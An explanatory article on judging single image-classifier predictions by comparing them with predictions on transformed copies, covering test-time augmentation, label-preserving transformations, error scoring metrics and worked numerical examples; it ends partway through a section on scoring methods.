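# Testing a classifier's prediction by transforming its input

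## What a consistency check is and the argument for it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" or "truck". Developers usually judge it by its accuracy, the share of test pictures it labels correctly. A consistency check helps them judge whether to trust the label on one particular picture. It compares the classifier's label for that picture with its labels for altered copies, such as a mirror image or a slightly tighter crop. A picture and its mirror image show the same object, so if the classifier labels one "cat" and the other "dog", at least one label is wrong. The check can reveal this error without anyone knowing the correct label.

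A classifier's overall accuracy doesn't show whether a particular prediction is correct. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, give the examples of a radiology triage tool and an inspection camera. For each image, someone must decide whether to accept the classifier's prediction or have a person check it. This is a case of misclassification detection, the task of ranking or flagging individual predictions by how likely they are to be wrong, without knowing the true labels.

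### From pixels to a label

The classifiers in question are neural networks. Developers train them on labelled pictures, adjusting millions of internal numbers until the outputs mostly match the labels. Given a new picture, the trained network computes one raw score for each class, called a logit. A formula named softmax then turns the logits $z$ into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

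Suppose a picture gets logits of 4 for cat, 3 for dog and 2 for fox. Softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The label is cat, the class with the largest value, and that value, 0.67, is the softmax confidence. The margin is the gap between the two largest logits, here 1. Because softmax uses exponentials, small changes in the logits can change the confidence considerably. Raising the cat logit from 4 to 5 increases the confidence from 0.67 to 0.84.

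A confidence score of 0.84 does not generally mean that a prediction has an 84% chance of being right. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. On real test pictures, wrong predictions averaged 86% confidence for the digits, 80% for a set of small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and 66% for a similar set in a hundred classes (CIFAR-100). A more recent ten-class network, in *ShiftGuard* (2026), was also overconfident, with a mean confidence of 98.1% on a sample where its accuracy was 92.4%.

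Low softmax confidence is still the usual warning sign of an error. Wrong predictions can have high confidence, but they generally have lower confidence than correct ones, so ranking predictions by confidence tends to put the doubtful ones at the bottom. Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2020), in *Classification Confidence Estimation with Test-Time Data-Augmentation*, trace the idea to work by Cordella and colleagues in 1995. Using softmax confidence takes no extra computation, because the classifier has already produced the number, so a consistency check has to improve on it to be worth running.

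### Averaging the copies and comparing them

Running a trained classifier on several altered copies of one input goes by the name of test-time augmentation. ("Augmentation" comes from training, where developers add altered copies of the training pictures to stretch the data.) It began as a way to gain accuracy. In 2012 Krizhevsky and colleagues, whose network AlexNet set off the modern use of neural networks in vision, cut five patches from each test picture, added the mirror image of each patch, and averaged the ten sets of softmax probabilities. Kim, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Learning Loss for Test-Time Augmentation*, write the general recipe as

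$$y = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i=1}^{|T|} f(\tau_i(x))$$

where $x$ is the picture, each $\tau_i$ is one of the $|T|$ transformations, and $f$ is the classifier. The average smooths out the bad luck of any single crop.

Averaging predictions over transformed copies usually improves accuracy a little, but the small net gain combines many corrections with many new errors. Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2021), in *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*, averaged over 30 copies of each picture, made from two flips, five crops and three scales. For one standard network on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes, a little over a third of the labels that the averaging changed were wrong after the change. Better training has since reduced the gain. Chen, Foit and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?*, used patches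 of stained tissue, which have no right way up, so they could average over all eight rotations and reflections of a square. On the hardest of their patch datasets, this added 1.98 percentage points of accuracy for general-purpose networks and only 0.50 for networks specialised in tissue. They also found that averaging only where the first prediction was uncertain, on about 13% of the patches, recovered most of the benefit.

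A consistency check measures how much the classifier's outputs for the same copies differ, instead of averaging them to get a better label. For example, *TriScore* (2026) measures how far the class probabilities for an image's mirror image and its central crop at 90% scale depart from those for the original.

The following example of what the comparison can detect is based on an illustration in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations* (Bahat and Shakhnarovich, 2018), with invented numbers. Photo A shows a cat and photo B shows a dog. The classifier labels both "cat" with a softmax confidence of 0.80, so this confidence cannot distinguish the correct label from the wrong one.

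| Version | Photo A: cat | Photo A: dog | Photo B: cat | Photo B: dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Mirror image | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Greyscale | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| Higher contrast | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

The probabilities for photo A barely change under these transformations, so the classifier is close to invariant on that photo. For photo B they change a lot, and mirroring changes the predicted class from cat to dog, which is called a label flip. Averaging the four rows for photo B gives 0.60 for cat and 0.34 for dog, so the predicted label is still wrong, but comparing the rows flags the prediction as possibly wrong.

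### Three kinds of error

A classifier can go wrong in quite different circumstances, and a check that works in one may be useless in another.

A classifier makes ordinary mistakes on familiar data, meaning pictures of the kind it saw in training. These mistakes tend to cluster where classes look alike. In *ShiftGuard*'s test, the two most common confusions were dogs labelled as cats (67) and cats labelled as dogs (66), and the network recognised 97.1% of the cars but only 83.7% of the cats.

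Other mistakes occur when the input differs from the training data. For example, the camera may be noisier than the ones that took the training pictures, the weather may be bad, or the object may belong to a class that the classifier has no label for. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution. When the object's class has no label, every available answer is wrong, so the best result a check can produce is a refusal to answer.

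An adversary causes the remaining mistakes by altering a picture's pixels, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns a wrong label. Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, call these adversarial errors and distinguish them from "natural" ones, which nobody intended. The distinction matters because an attack can make the classifier very confident in the wrong class. Ranking predictions by softmax confidence then puts these errors at the top, where they do the most harm. Kalita and Singh tested clean, corrupted and attacked pictures separately, and the value of a consistency check differed sharply between them.

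### Scoring an error detector

A detector gives each prediction a score, such as the softmax confidence, the share of transformed copies of the input that keep the label, or a combination of the two. Researchers judge the score by how well it ranks correct predictions above wrong ones. The user sorts the predictions by score and accepts them from the top down. Coverage is the share of predictions accepted, and risk is the error rate among them. For example, if the classifier gets seven of ten pictures right, accepting all ten predictions gives a coverage of 100% and a risk of 30%.

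| Rank | Confidence | Prediction | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.98 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.96 | wrong | 30% | 33% |
| 4 | 0.95 | right | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.91 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.88 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | 0.80 | right | 70% | 14% |
| 8 | 0.72 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 0.65 | right | 90% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.51 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

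AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes the ranking as the chance that a randomly picked correct prediction scores higher than a randomly picked wrong one. Seven correct and three wrong predictions make 21 pairs. The wrong prediction at rank 3 has two correct ones above it, the one at rank 8 has six, and the one at rank 10 has all seven. So 15 of the 21 pairs are in the right order, which gives an AUROC of 0.71. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured 0.97, 0.93 and 0.87 for softmax confidence on their three sets of pictures. Wrong predictions on those same sets averaged high confidence, so a score can be badly inflated and still rank well.

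The confident error at rank 3 causes most of the misordered pairs in the table. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, point out that deployed vision systems accept confident predictions automatically, so such errors pass through without review. A consistency check is meant to catch them. Suppose the picture at rank 3 changes its label when mirrored, none of the correctly classified pictures does, and the detector moves the rank 3 picture to the bottom of the list. Then 20 of the 21 pairs are in order, AUROC rises to 0.95, and the user can accept the top six predictions without accepting an error.

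A more accurate classifier makes fewer errors, so its risk is lower at most levels of coverage even if its ranking is no better. To compare classifiers, Shin and Kim therefore average the risk over all levels of coverage and subtract the average that a perfect ranking would give. In the original table the average risk is 0.187. It would be 0.065 with all three errors ranked at the bottom, so the imperfect ranking accounts for the other 0.122. AUROC has a similar weakness, and Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2020) warn against comparing AUROC values unless they come from exactly the same classifier.

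### The argument in five premises

The case for the check is easy to feel and less easy to state. Written out, it needs five premises:

1. The transformation keeps the true label.
2. The classifier handles the copy about as well as the original.
3. Wrong predictions change more often than correct ones.
4. This difference is not already visible in the softmax confidence.
5. Nobody has chosen the input to pass the check.

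If all five hold, we should trust a prediction less than its confidence suggests when it changes across copies, and somewhat more when it stays the same.

If premise 1 holds, a classifier that gives a picture and its transformed copy different labels must be wrong about at least one of them. Otherwise, both labels may be correct. For example, a 6 turned upside down is a 9, so a classifier should label the two images differently.

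The guarantee doesn't establish which of the two answers is wrong, though, and the user cares about the original. The argument therefore also needs Premise 2. If the classifier is poor at copies of that type, most disagreements are mistakes on the copy and are only weak evidence against the original label. In *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, Medeiros (2026) trained four kinds of classifier on each of three sets of medical pictures only 28 pixels wide, without altered copies in the training data. Predictions were then averaged over 50 copies made with ordinary flips, small rotations, crops and colour changes. Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 combinations, and for one network on colon tissue it fell from 87.0% to 55.4%. Medeiros attributes this mainly to a mismatch between the altered copies and the statistics that the networks had stored from unaltered training pictures. Although the experiment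 measured averaging, a consistency check on that network would also have flagged many correct predictions.

Premise 3 is an empirical claim, and the observation behind the first error detectors of this type. Bahat and Shakhnarovich offer a rationale for it in their 2020 paper. They treat the picture as one of many possible shots of the same scene, such as shots from the other side, closer up or in different light. The classifier has some accuracy on that scene, and the altered copies are an easy way to sample it. If the classifier is reliable there, most of the shots get the right label and so agree, whereas if its labels are close to random, they vary from shot to shot. The true label is unknown, so the check has to use agreement as a proxy for accuracy, and a classifier that makes the same mistake on every shot will look reliable.

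Bahat and colleagues argue that premise 3 holds even for classifiers trained on mirrored pictures, a routine practice that might be expected to stop mirroring from affecting the output. They explain that such training rewards the right label on each version separately and never requires the outputs for two versions of one picture to match. They also compared two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one trained with mirrored pictures and one without, and found no meaningful difference in how well the check rejected errors.

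Even if wrong predictions change much more often than correct ones, the check is only a modest error detector. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 pictures right, and that labels flip for 40% of the wrong predictions and 5% of the correct ones. The check flags 40 errors and 45 correct predictions, so more than half of the alarms are false. Among the 915 predictions that don't flip, 60 are still wrong. Their error rate is 6.6%, compared with 10% for all predictions, which is a useful reduction but far from a guarantee that an unflagged prediction is correct.

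The check is worth having only if premise 4 holds, meaning that among pictures with equal confidence, like photos A and B, the wrong ones still change more. Each copy requires another run of the classifier, and if the 40 flagged errors all had a confidence below 0.6, a simple threshold would have caught them without the extra runs. The premise could be true, since softmax confidence is a single number computed from hundreds of internal features. Shin and Kim calculate that in one common network, small changes along 767 of 768 directions among those features leave it almost unchanged. The number therefore leaves out information, but mirroring and cropping may not recover any that bears on correctness. Softmax confidence has also proved hard to beat on ordinary photographs, so this looks like the weakest of the five premises.

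Premise 5 assumes that nobody chose the input for its ability to pass the check. Bahat and colleagues distinguish attackers who know only the classifier from attackers who also know the detector. Attackers in the second group can violate the premise by searching for a picture whose label is wrong but stays the same under every transformation in the check. A clerk who rescans a rejected form until the system accepts it also violates the premise, even without malice.

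## Which transformations make a fair test

The first two premises are that an altered copy has the same right answer as the original and that the classifier handles it about as well. A copy can easily satisfy one premise but not the other. For example, an upside-down truck is still a truck, but a classifier that has only seen upright trucks may well call it something else.

### Labels, groups and orbits

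Let $y(x)$ denote the true label of a picture $x$. A transformation $\tau$ is label-preserving on a set of pictures if $y(\tau(x)) = y(x)$ for every picture in the set. A classifier $f$ is invariant under $\tau$ if $f(\tau(x)) = f(x)$. A consistency check relies on label preservation and measures how far the classifier is from being invariant.

Some transformations form what mathematicians call a group. A group includes the transformation that does nothing, an undo for each of its members, and the result of applying any two members in a row. Mirroring gives a group of two, because mirroring twice restores the picture. The quarter turns and reflections of a square give a group of eight, the same eight that Chen and colleagues averaged over on tissue. The orbit of a picture under a group $G$ is the set of pictures that the group can turn it into:

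$$G \cdot x = \{\, g(x) : g \in G \,\}$$

If every member of the group preserves labels, the whole orbit shares one label, so any disagreement on the orbit reveals an error. (Some methods instead search the orbit for the version that looks most like the training data.)

The group idea also implies that small rotations can be relied on to preserve a digit's label only if the digit starts roughly upright. If a 2° rotation preserved the label of every picture of a digit, ninety such rotations in a row would too, and an upside-down 6 would still be a 6 and not a 9. *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022) gives 1° to 30° as a helpful range for most image classification and calls large angles unsafe for digits.

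Many useful transformations don't belong to any group because they can't be undone. Cropping discards pixels, and JPEG compression discards detail. Shifts form a group if the columns that leave on the left reappear on the right, but no camera produces such a picture. When a camera turns slightly, one strip of the scene leaves the frame and a new strip enters.

### The same flip can be fair for one question and unfair for another

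The left and right retinas are roughly mirror images of each other. *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023) describes a network that predicts a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. The researchers mirrored every photograph of a right eye so that it looked like a left one, and the predictions improved. Mirroring doesn't change the patient's sex, but it would have changed the correct answer if the network had been predicting which eye the photograph shows.

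Chest pictures have the same problem. *Medical Vision Language Pretraining* (2023) points out that after a flip, a report about the left lung describes the wrong side of the picture. For most lung diseases, the side doesn't matter to the diagnosis. *Checklist for responsible deep learning modeling of medical images* (2020) lists exceptions, including diseases of particular lobes and dextrocardia, a condition in which the heart points to the right, as it appears to in a mirrored picture of a healthy chest.

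Models that answer typed questions about pictures make this harder, since the user can ask anything. Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as Inductive Bias*, trained such models to give the same answer to a picture and a rotated copy. They first set aside every question containing a word such as "left", "top", "behind" or "clockwise", which cut their 8,082 mathematics and logic problems to about 7,000. A word filter is a crude tool. "What time does the clock show?" would pass it, and a rotation can change that answer. (Rewording the question, instead of altering the picture, carries the same risk.)

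Crops can change the correct label of an ordinary photograph too. ImageNet gives each photograph one label even if it shows several things. When Shanmugam and colleagues investigated why averaging over copies had made correct predictions wrong, they found that crops shifted predictions toward smaller or off-centre objects, in one case from "palace" to "dome". Photographs with a piano and a trombone, or a plate and guacamole, were prone to the same switch. "Dome" is a fair description of a crop that is mostly dome, so a check would record a label flip even though the original label was correct.

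Some classes also depend on a cue that a crop or zoom destroys. Leatherback turtles differ from terrapins partly in size, which a close-up hides. On a set of 102 kinds of flower, averaging over crops helped most with roses, whose petal texture survives cropping. It did the most harm with bougainvilleas, which have a distinctive white stamen that a crop can cut off. Shanmugam and colleagues fitted a weight for each of their 30 copies, and the copies with a 10% zoom got zero weight for every network they tried on ImageNet, even though a 10% zoom looks harmless to a person.

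Developers can directly test whether a transformation preserves the label by showing the altered copies to a judge who doesn't know the original label. Kalita and Singh did this for six mild changes: a 2° rotation, 10% more brightness, 10% more contrast, faint noise, a slight blur and JPEG compression. Their judge, a vision-language model, gave the original class to all 360 altered pictures and to 60 unaltered ones mixed in with them. With no failures in 360, the true failure rate is probably below 1%. The screening covered three sets of everyday pictures but not the retinal scans they also used, where a mistake would be harder to see.

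### One transformation at a time

Bahat and Shakhnarovich measured how much different transformations disturb a classifier. They kept the label predicted for each original image but ranked the predictions by the softmax confidence on one transformed copy. If the classifier handles the copy as well as the original, this ranking should be nearly as good as ranking by confidence on the original. Their score is based on risk and coverage, and runs from 0 for the worst possible ranking to 100 for a perfect one.

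| Copy used for ranking | House numbers (SVHN) | Small photos (CIFAR-100) | Larger photos (STL-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.1 | 85.8 | 88.7 |
| Horizontal flip | 38.6 | 85.3 | 89.0 |
| 5 pixels down | 68.0 | 82.1 | 88.7 |
| 5 pixels up | 67.4 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| 3° rotation | 66.6 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| Vertical flip | 39.4 | 55.5 | 56.3 |
| Red and blue swapped | 67.3 | 63.4 | 77.9 |

The horizontal flip ruins the ranking for house numbers but hardly affects it for photographs. Swapping red and blue has roughly the opposite effect, because house numbers come in all colours but few dogs are blue. A five-pixel shift is about a sixth of the width of a CIFAR-100 picture and a twentieth of an STL-10 one, which may explain why shifts worsened the ranking on CIFAR-100 but not on STL-10. However, the house-number pictures are as small as CIFAR-100's, and shifts hardly affected their ranking.

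Turning a photograph upside down doesn't change its label, so the large drops in the vertical flip row on both sets of photographs must come from the second premise, because the classifier is bad at upside-down pictures. Even on house numbers, the horizontal flip fails partly for this reason, since a mirrored 4 doesn't become another digit and is a shape the classifier wasn't trained on.

These scores come from a tuning sample of 2% to 10% of each validation set, so a gap of a point or less means little, but a drop of 30 points is meaningful. Bahat and Shakhnarovich used the sample to pick a separate set of transformations for each dataset. The set for house numbers has 17 shifts and no flips, while the set for ImageNet mixes flips, small rotations, zooms, shifts and brightness changes.

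An unfair transformation can still look useful. Thapa and Karki (2026), in *Barnamala*, trained networks to read 46 handwritten characters of Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Nepali. Mirrored characters don't exist in the script, so they kept mirror images out of training. Single networks made between 30 and 43 errors on 13,800 test pictures. When each network's output was averaged over a picture and its mirror image, errors rose to 88 and 102 for the two worst-affected networks. Yet when they did the same with nine networks combined, errors fell from 30 to 28, and this was the only comparison in the study to reach statistical significance. They were right to reject this result as invalid, because combining the networks had hidden the damage to the individual ones.

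### A harmless change can still be unfamiliar

Averaging predictions over altered copies of a picture can lower accuracy when the copies are new to the classifier, even if they preserve the label. Medeiros found such losses on small medical pictures. The three collections show colon tissue in nine classes, skin lesions in seven, and blood cells in eight. The four models range from logistic regression, which weighs the raw pixels, to ResNet-18, a convolutional network that slides small pattern detectors across the picture and has about 11 million adjustable numbers. Medeiros averaged over 1 to 100 altered copies and left the original out. The copies combined flips, rotations of up to 15°, crops, changes in brightness and contrast, and a blur. The table gives accuracy on the original pictures and for an average over 50 copies.

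| Model | Colon tissue | Skin lesions | Blood cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.513 → 0.460 | 0.673 → 0.669 | 0.747 → 0.671 |
| Two-layer network | 0.504 → 0.499 | 0.684 → 0.684 | 0.795 → 0.707 |
| Small convolutional network | 0.881 → 0.596 | 0.757 → 0.732 | 0.945 → 0.798 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.870 → 0.554 | 0.742 → 0.758 | 0.957 → 0.857 |

Three of the 11 falls were smaller than one percentage point, and ResNet-18 gained 1.6 points on skin lesions. Taking a majority vote, or giving more weight to copies the classifier was more confident about, made little difference.

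For a consistency check, the result with a single altered copy matters more than the average of 50. On colon tissue, ResNet-18's accuracy fell by about 43 points, to roughly 44%, when one altered copy replaced the original. Averaging over more copies recovered some of the loss, which contradicts Medeiros's description of the harm as growing steadily with the number of copies. Averaging would remove most random noise in the predictions, so a loss that persists at 100 copies means the classifier is systematically wrong about such pictures.

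If a classifier has accuracy $a$ on the originals and $b$ on the copies, then at least $a - b$ of all its predictions go from right to wrong. Here that is at least 43% of the pictures. The classifier was wrong on only 13% of the originals, so even if all of those predictions changed too, more than three quarters of the alarms would be false. Anyone with labelled pictures can measure $a$ and $b$ before using a transformation. A large gap rules the transformation out, but a small one doesn't prove it safe, because right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right changes can cancel.

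#### The batch-normalization explanation

The stored statistics that Medeiros blames belong to batch normalization, a step inside many convolutional networks that rescales each internal feature $h$:

$$\hat h = \frac{h - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. During training the network maintains running estimates of the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of each feature, which it continues to use after training. Suppose a feature averaged 2 on the training pictures, with a standard deviation of 1, and averages 3 on rotated copies. The network still subtracts 2, so the feature reaches the next layer one standard deviation too high. The same happens to many other features, and the distortions build up from layer to layer.

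Several results fit this account. The two convolutional networks, which use batch normalization, had the largest losses. Changing brightness, contrast and sharpness, which leaves everything in place, did less harm than flipping, rotating and cropping. With 25 copies of each blood-cell picture, ResNet-18 scored 0.901 with the brightness, contrast and sharpness changes and 0.881 with the flips, rotations and crops. Medeiros also re-estimated the stored means and variances from altered pictures. With ten copies of each blood-cell picture plus the original, this cut ResNet-18's loss from 7.2 points to 1.3.

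On colon tissue, however, where the damage was worst, the same repair increased it. Logistic regression has no batch normalization and still lost 7.7 points on blood cells, so batch normalization can't be the whole explanation. Medeiros names two other likely causes, the loss of fine texture and the low resolution, since a 15° rotation changes a large share of the pixels in such a small image. Separating the causes would require a convolutional network without batch normalization and another trained on altered copies of the images, and the study has neither.

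Adding the original to the average helped when there was only one copy, cutting the small convolutional network's loss on colon tissue from 37.0 points to 8.6. With ten copies, most of the benefit was gone because the copies outnumbered the original. This remedy doesn't help a consistency check, which already includes the original. The prediction for a copy that the classifier can't handle will still differ from the prediction for the original.

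Flips can suit tissue. Chen and colleagues gained accuracy on tissue patches by averaging over flips and quarter turns with large pretrained networks, whereas Medeiros trained small networks from scratch on tiny, unflipped pictures. *Segmentation Confidence for Arbitrary CNNs* (2026), which tests networks that outline organs in medical scans, uses flipped copies only with networks trained with flips, which seems sensible. For two networks trained without any altered copies, it instead adds random noise to a fifth of the scan's points.

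#### Visible size is a poor guide

A small change to the pixels can still flip many correct predictions. Kalita and Singh measured how much each of six transformations changed the pixels and how often it flipped the predicted label, using four convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10, raising the brightness by 10% changed the pixels about twice as much as JPEG compression did, but flipped only 2.8% of the labels, compared with 21.7% for compression. The networks were wrong on about 14% of the pictures, so even if compression had flipped every wrong prediction, more than a third of its flips would still have changed correct ones.

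The ranking of the changes doesn't carry over to other data either. On the retinal scans, compression flipped only 2.3% of the labels and faint noise flipped 21.9%. The 2° rotation flipped none because it left the images unchanged. In a picture 28 pixels wide, a 2° turn moves even the corner pixels by less than half a pixel in each direction, and the rotation method rounds every pixel back to where it started. One sixth of the stability score on those scans was therefore guaranteed. Checking that a copy differs from the original before counting its agreement as evidence would avoid this problem.

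### Shifts of a single pixel

Even a one-pixel shift can change a convolutional network's prediction, though these networks were expected to be unaffected by it. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested six ready-made networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. When they shrank each photograph, pasted it onto a black background and moved it by one pixel, the predicted label changed up to about 30% of the time. When they instead moved a cropping window by one pixel within the full photograph, which resembles the way developers train these networks, the label changed 5% to 7% of the time for most networks and 14% for one. Because the shift was equally small in both versions, much of the instability in the first seems to come from the unusual framing.

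The immunity fails because networks save computation by keeping only every second value of their maps at several stages. A convolutional layer produces a map of where a pattern occurs, and if the picture moves, the map moves with it. Adding up the whole map would give the same total wherever the pattern was. But when every second value is dropped, a detector that responds at exactly one position keeps its response only if that position is even, so a one-pixel shift can switch it off. In one of the networks, these stages multiply to a factor of 60, so exact invariance holds only for shifts by multiples of 60 pixels in both directions, or one shift in 3,600.

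Newer networks are less sensitive to small shifts. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, moved a cropping window by one pixel in a random direction. The label changed on 5.5% of photographs for ResNet-50, a network from 2015, and on 2.4% for DINOv2, a newer network pretrained on a huge collection of unlabelled images. When they picked the most harmful one-pixel shift for each photograph, DINOv2's figure rose to 6.6%. Their headline figure of about 40% measures how often the worst one-pixel shift changed a photograph's closest match among others in the same class, based on the network's internal descriptions, rather than its label.

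A very gentle transformation has its own weakness as a test, because it may flip too few labels to expose most errors. DINOv2 mislabelled about 16% of those photographs. Even if every label flip from a random one-pixel shift had fallen on an error, the shift would have exposed only about 15% of the errors. A nine-pixel shift flipped 4.1% of the labels, so it could have exposed at most about 26% of the errors, but larger shifts also tend to make worse copies. Bahat and Shakhnarovich found that the ranking score fell as the shift grew.

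Comparing predictions across more transformed copies can catch more errors, but it also raises more false alarms. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) tested a vision transformer, a type of network that divides the picture into patches, on every whole-pixel shift of up to six pixels in each direction, 169 positions in all. The network labelled 82.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 70.9% correctly at every position. A check that raised an alarm at any disagreement among the 169 would have flagged more than an eighth of the correct predictions. Scores that combine many copies need a better balance between catching errors and raising false alarms.

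Models that answer questions about pictures have the same sensitivity. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) describes a case where moving a picture two pixels to the left changed the answer. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-2B and reports that shifting the picture, or padding or cropping it, changed the answer for 16% to 17% of pictures. Laying text over the picture changed the answer for about 24%. These rates count a picture if any of several altered copies changes the answer, so they aren't comparable with the rates for one random shift. The model has only two billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

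### Training on the same transformations

Developers can make the copies familiar to the classifier by training on them, which supports the second premise but also removes some of the disagreement that the check relies on. Bahat and Shakhnarovich compared two STL-10 classifiers of the same design, one trained with mirrored pictures and one without. Ranking by the mirrored copy alone lowered the score of the classifier trained without them from 89.9 to 86.8 and left the other's about the same, so training did make the mirrored copy a better stand-in for the original.

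They then averaged the confidence over the original and its mirror image. This improved on plain softmax confidence by 1.39 points for the classifier trained without flips, but by only 0.25 for the one trained with them. With the full set of several dozen transformations, the gains were closer, at 1.84 and 1.28. An earlier comparison of two CIFAR-10 classifiers by Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich had found no meaningful difference. Each comparison used only one pair of classifiers, so the size of the effect is still uncertain. It is still a sensible precaution to include some transformations that the classifier didn't see in training, provided that it stays accurate on them.

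As an extreme case, one version of Michaeli and Soudry's transformer is designed to give the same label under every whole-pixel shift with wrap-around. It mislabels 18.7% of photographs, and a check based on those shifts would miss every one of these errors. Half-pixel shifts still changed 6% of its labels, so they could be used to test it. Their own design keeps 99.4% of its labels even under half-pixel shifts, and is wrong about as often.

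Ordinary training with altered copies of pictures rarely eliminates label flips. Azulay and Weiss argue that it teaches a network to ignore shifts only in pictures that resemble typical training pictures. If they are right, the remaining label flips should concentrate on unusual pictures, where a classifier is also more likely to be wrong. That would make the check better at detecting errors, but Azulay and Weiss measured instability without measuring its link with errors.

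Zou and colleagues rewarded their models for being right on both a picture and its rotated copy, with a bonus when the two answers were correct and agreed. They then tested the models on 754 geometry problems, each with its original diagram and a rotated one. Before this training, rotating the diagram changed Qwen2.5-VL-3B's answer from right to wrong on 78 problems and from wrong to right on 57. After training, it changed the answer from right to wrong on 43 and from wrong to right on 51.

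Most of the answer changes that the training removed would have been false alarms. The original answer was wrong in 42% of the changes before training and 54% after it. Training that rewarded correct answers without the bonus raised the share to 46%. These figures leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, which a check would also be right to flag. So a transformation can still work as a test after a model is trained on it, at least when the training rewards correct answers and not just agreement.

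## How disagreement becomes an error score

The third premise is that wrong predictions change more often than correct ones. Testing this requires experiments, but we can draw some conclusions from disagreement by logic alone.

If every picture in a collection has the same true label as its altered copy, each disagreement between the two predictions reveals at least one error. So if $e_0$ is the classifier's error rate on the originals, $e_1$ its error rate on the copies, and $d$ the share of pairs that get different labels, then

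$$e_0 + e_1 \ge d$$

Measuring $d$ requires no true labels. In Kalita and Singh's test on CIFAR-10, JPEG compression changed 21.7% of the networks' labels, and the networks mislabelled about 14% of the originals. They must therefore also have mislabelled at least about 8% of the compressed copies.

Several copies of the same input can have only one correct label. If a classifier labels five versions of a picture cat, cat, cat, dog and fox, at least two of the labels are wrong.

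Agreement does not limit how many errors a classifier can make. For example, a program that labels every picture "cat" gives the same label before and after any transformation, but it mislabels every picture of a dog.

Disagreement also doesn't show which label is wrong, and with more than two classes both can be. Chen and colleagues studied tissue patches whose label changed when they averaged over rotated and reflected copies, and tried to predict from the original output whether the change had corrected an error or introduced one. They tested the margin and the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread over the classes. Both gave an AUROC of about 0.56, close to guessing. A label change is therefore a reason to have a person check the image, but it gives little support for adopting the new label.

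### Five scores for one picture

Ranking predictions requires a score for each one, and researchers have computed that score in several ways. The example below uses a picture with the logits from the first section and two altered copies with invented logits.

| Version | Logits (cat, dog, fox) | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4, 3, 2 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Mirror image | 3, 4, 2 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 |
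| Crop | 5, 3, 2 | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 |

**The share of copies that keep the label.** If $\hat y$ is the label of the original and $\hat y^{(k)}$ the label of copy $k$ out of $K$, the score is

$$S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[\hat y^{(k)} = \hat y]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the labels match and 0 if they don't. The crop keeps the label "cat" and the mirror image loses it, so $S = 0.5$. This score is easy to explain and needs only labels, but it is coarse. Six copies allow just seven values, so large groups of predictions tie, most of them usually at 1.

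*To Adapt or Not to Adapt?* (2026) uses an undivided count of this kind to decide whether to adjust a vision-language model to a particular picture. If many copies already agree with the original, the adjustment probably won't help. The method first drops the copies on which the model is uncertain, which probably also removes some of the disagreement. A softer version also considers how similar the probabilities are and gives more weight to copies that agree with the original.

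**The mean change in confidence.** If $c$ is the largest probability for the original and $c^{(k)}$ the largest for copy $k$, then

$$D = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |c - c^{(k)}|$$

The mirror image adds nothing to this sum because its largest probability is also 0.665, even though that probability now belongs to "dog". The crop adds 0.179, even though it supports the original label more strongly than the original image did. The result is $D = 0.09$, which comes entirely from the copy that kept the label. Kalita and Singh point out that a label flip at equal confidence leaves $D$ near zero, and they always report $D$ next to $S$. They also average $S$ and $1 - D$, which gives 0.71 here.

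**The Kullback-Leibler divergence.** This is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities $q$ departs from another set $p$:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_c p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

The divergence is zero when the two sets are identical. Between the original and the mirror image it is $0.665\ln\frac{0.665}{0.245} + 0.245\ln\frac{0.245}{0.665} = 0.42$, because the fox term is zero. For the crop it is 0.10. The divergence therefore detects the label flip that $D$ misses, but it still counts the crop's higher probability for "cat" as a change. Bahat and colleagues reject a prediction when its divergence exceeds a chosen threshold.

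**The average probability of the predicted class.** Bahat and Shakhnarovich take the class predicted for the original and average its probability over the original and all the copies:

$$r = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K} p_{\hat y}(x_k)$$

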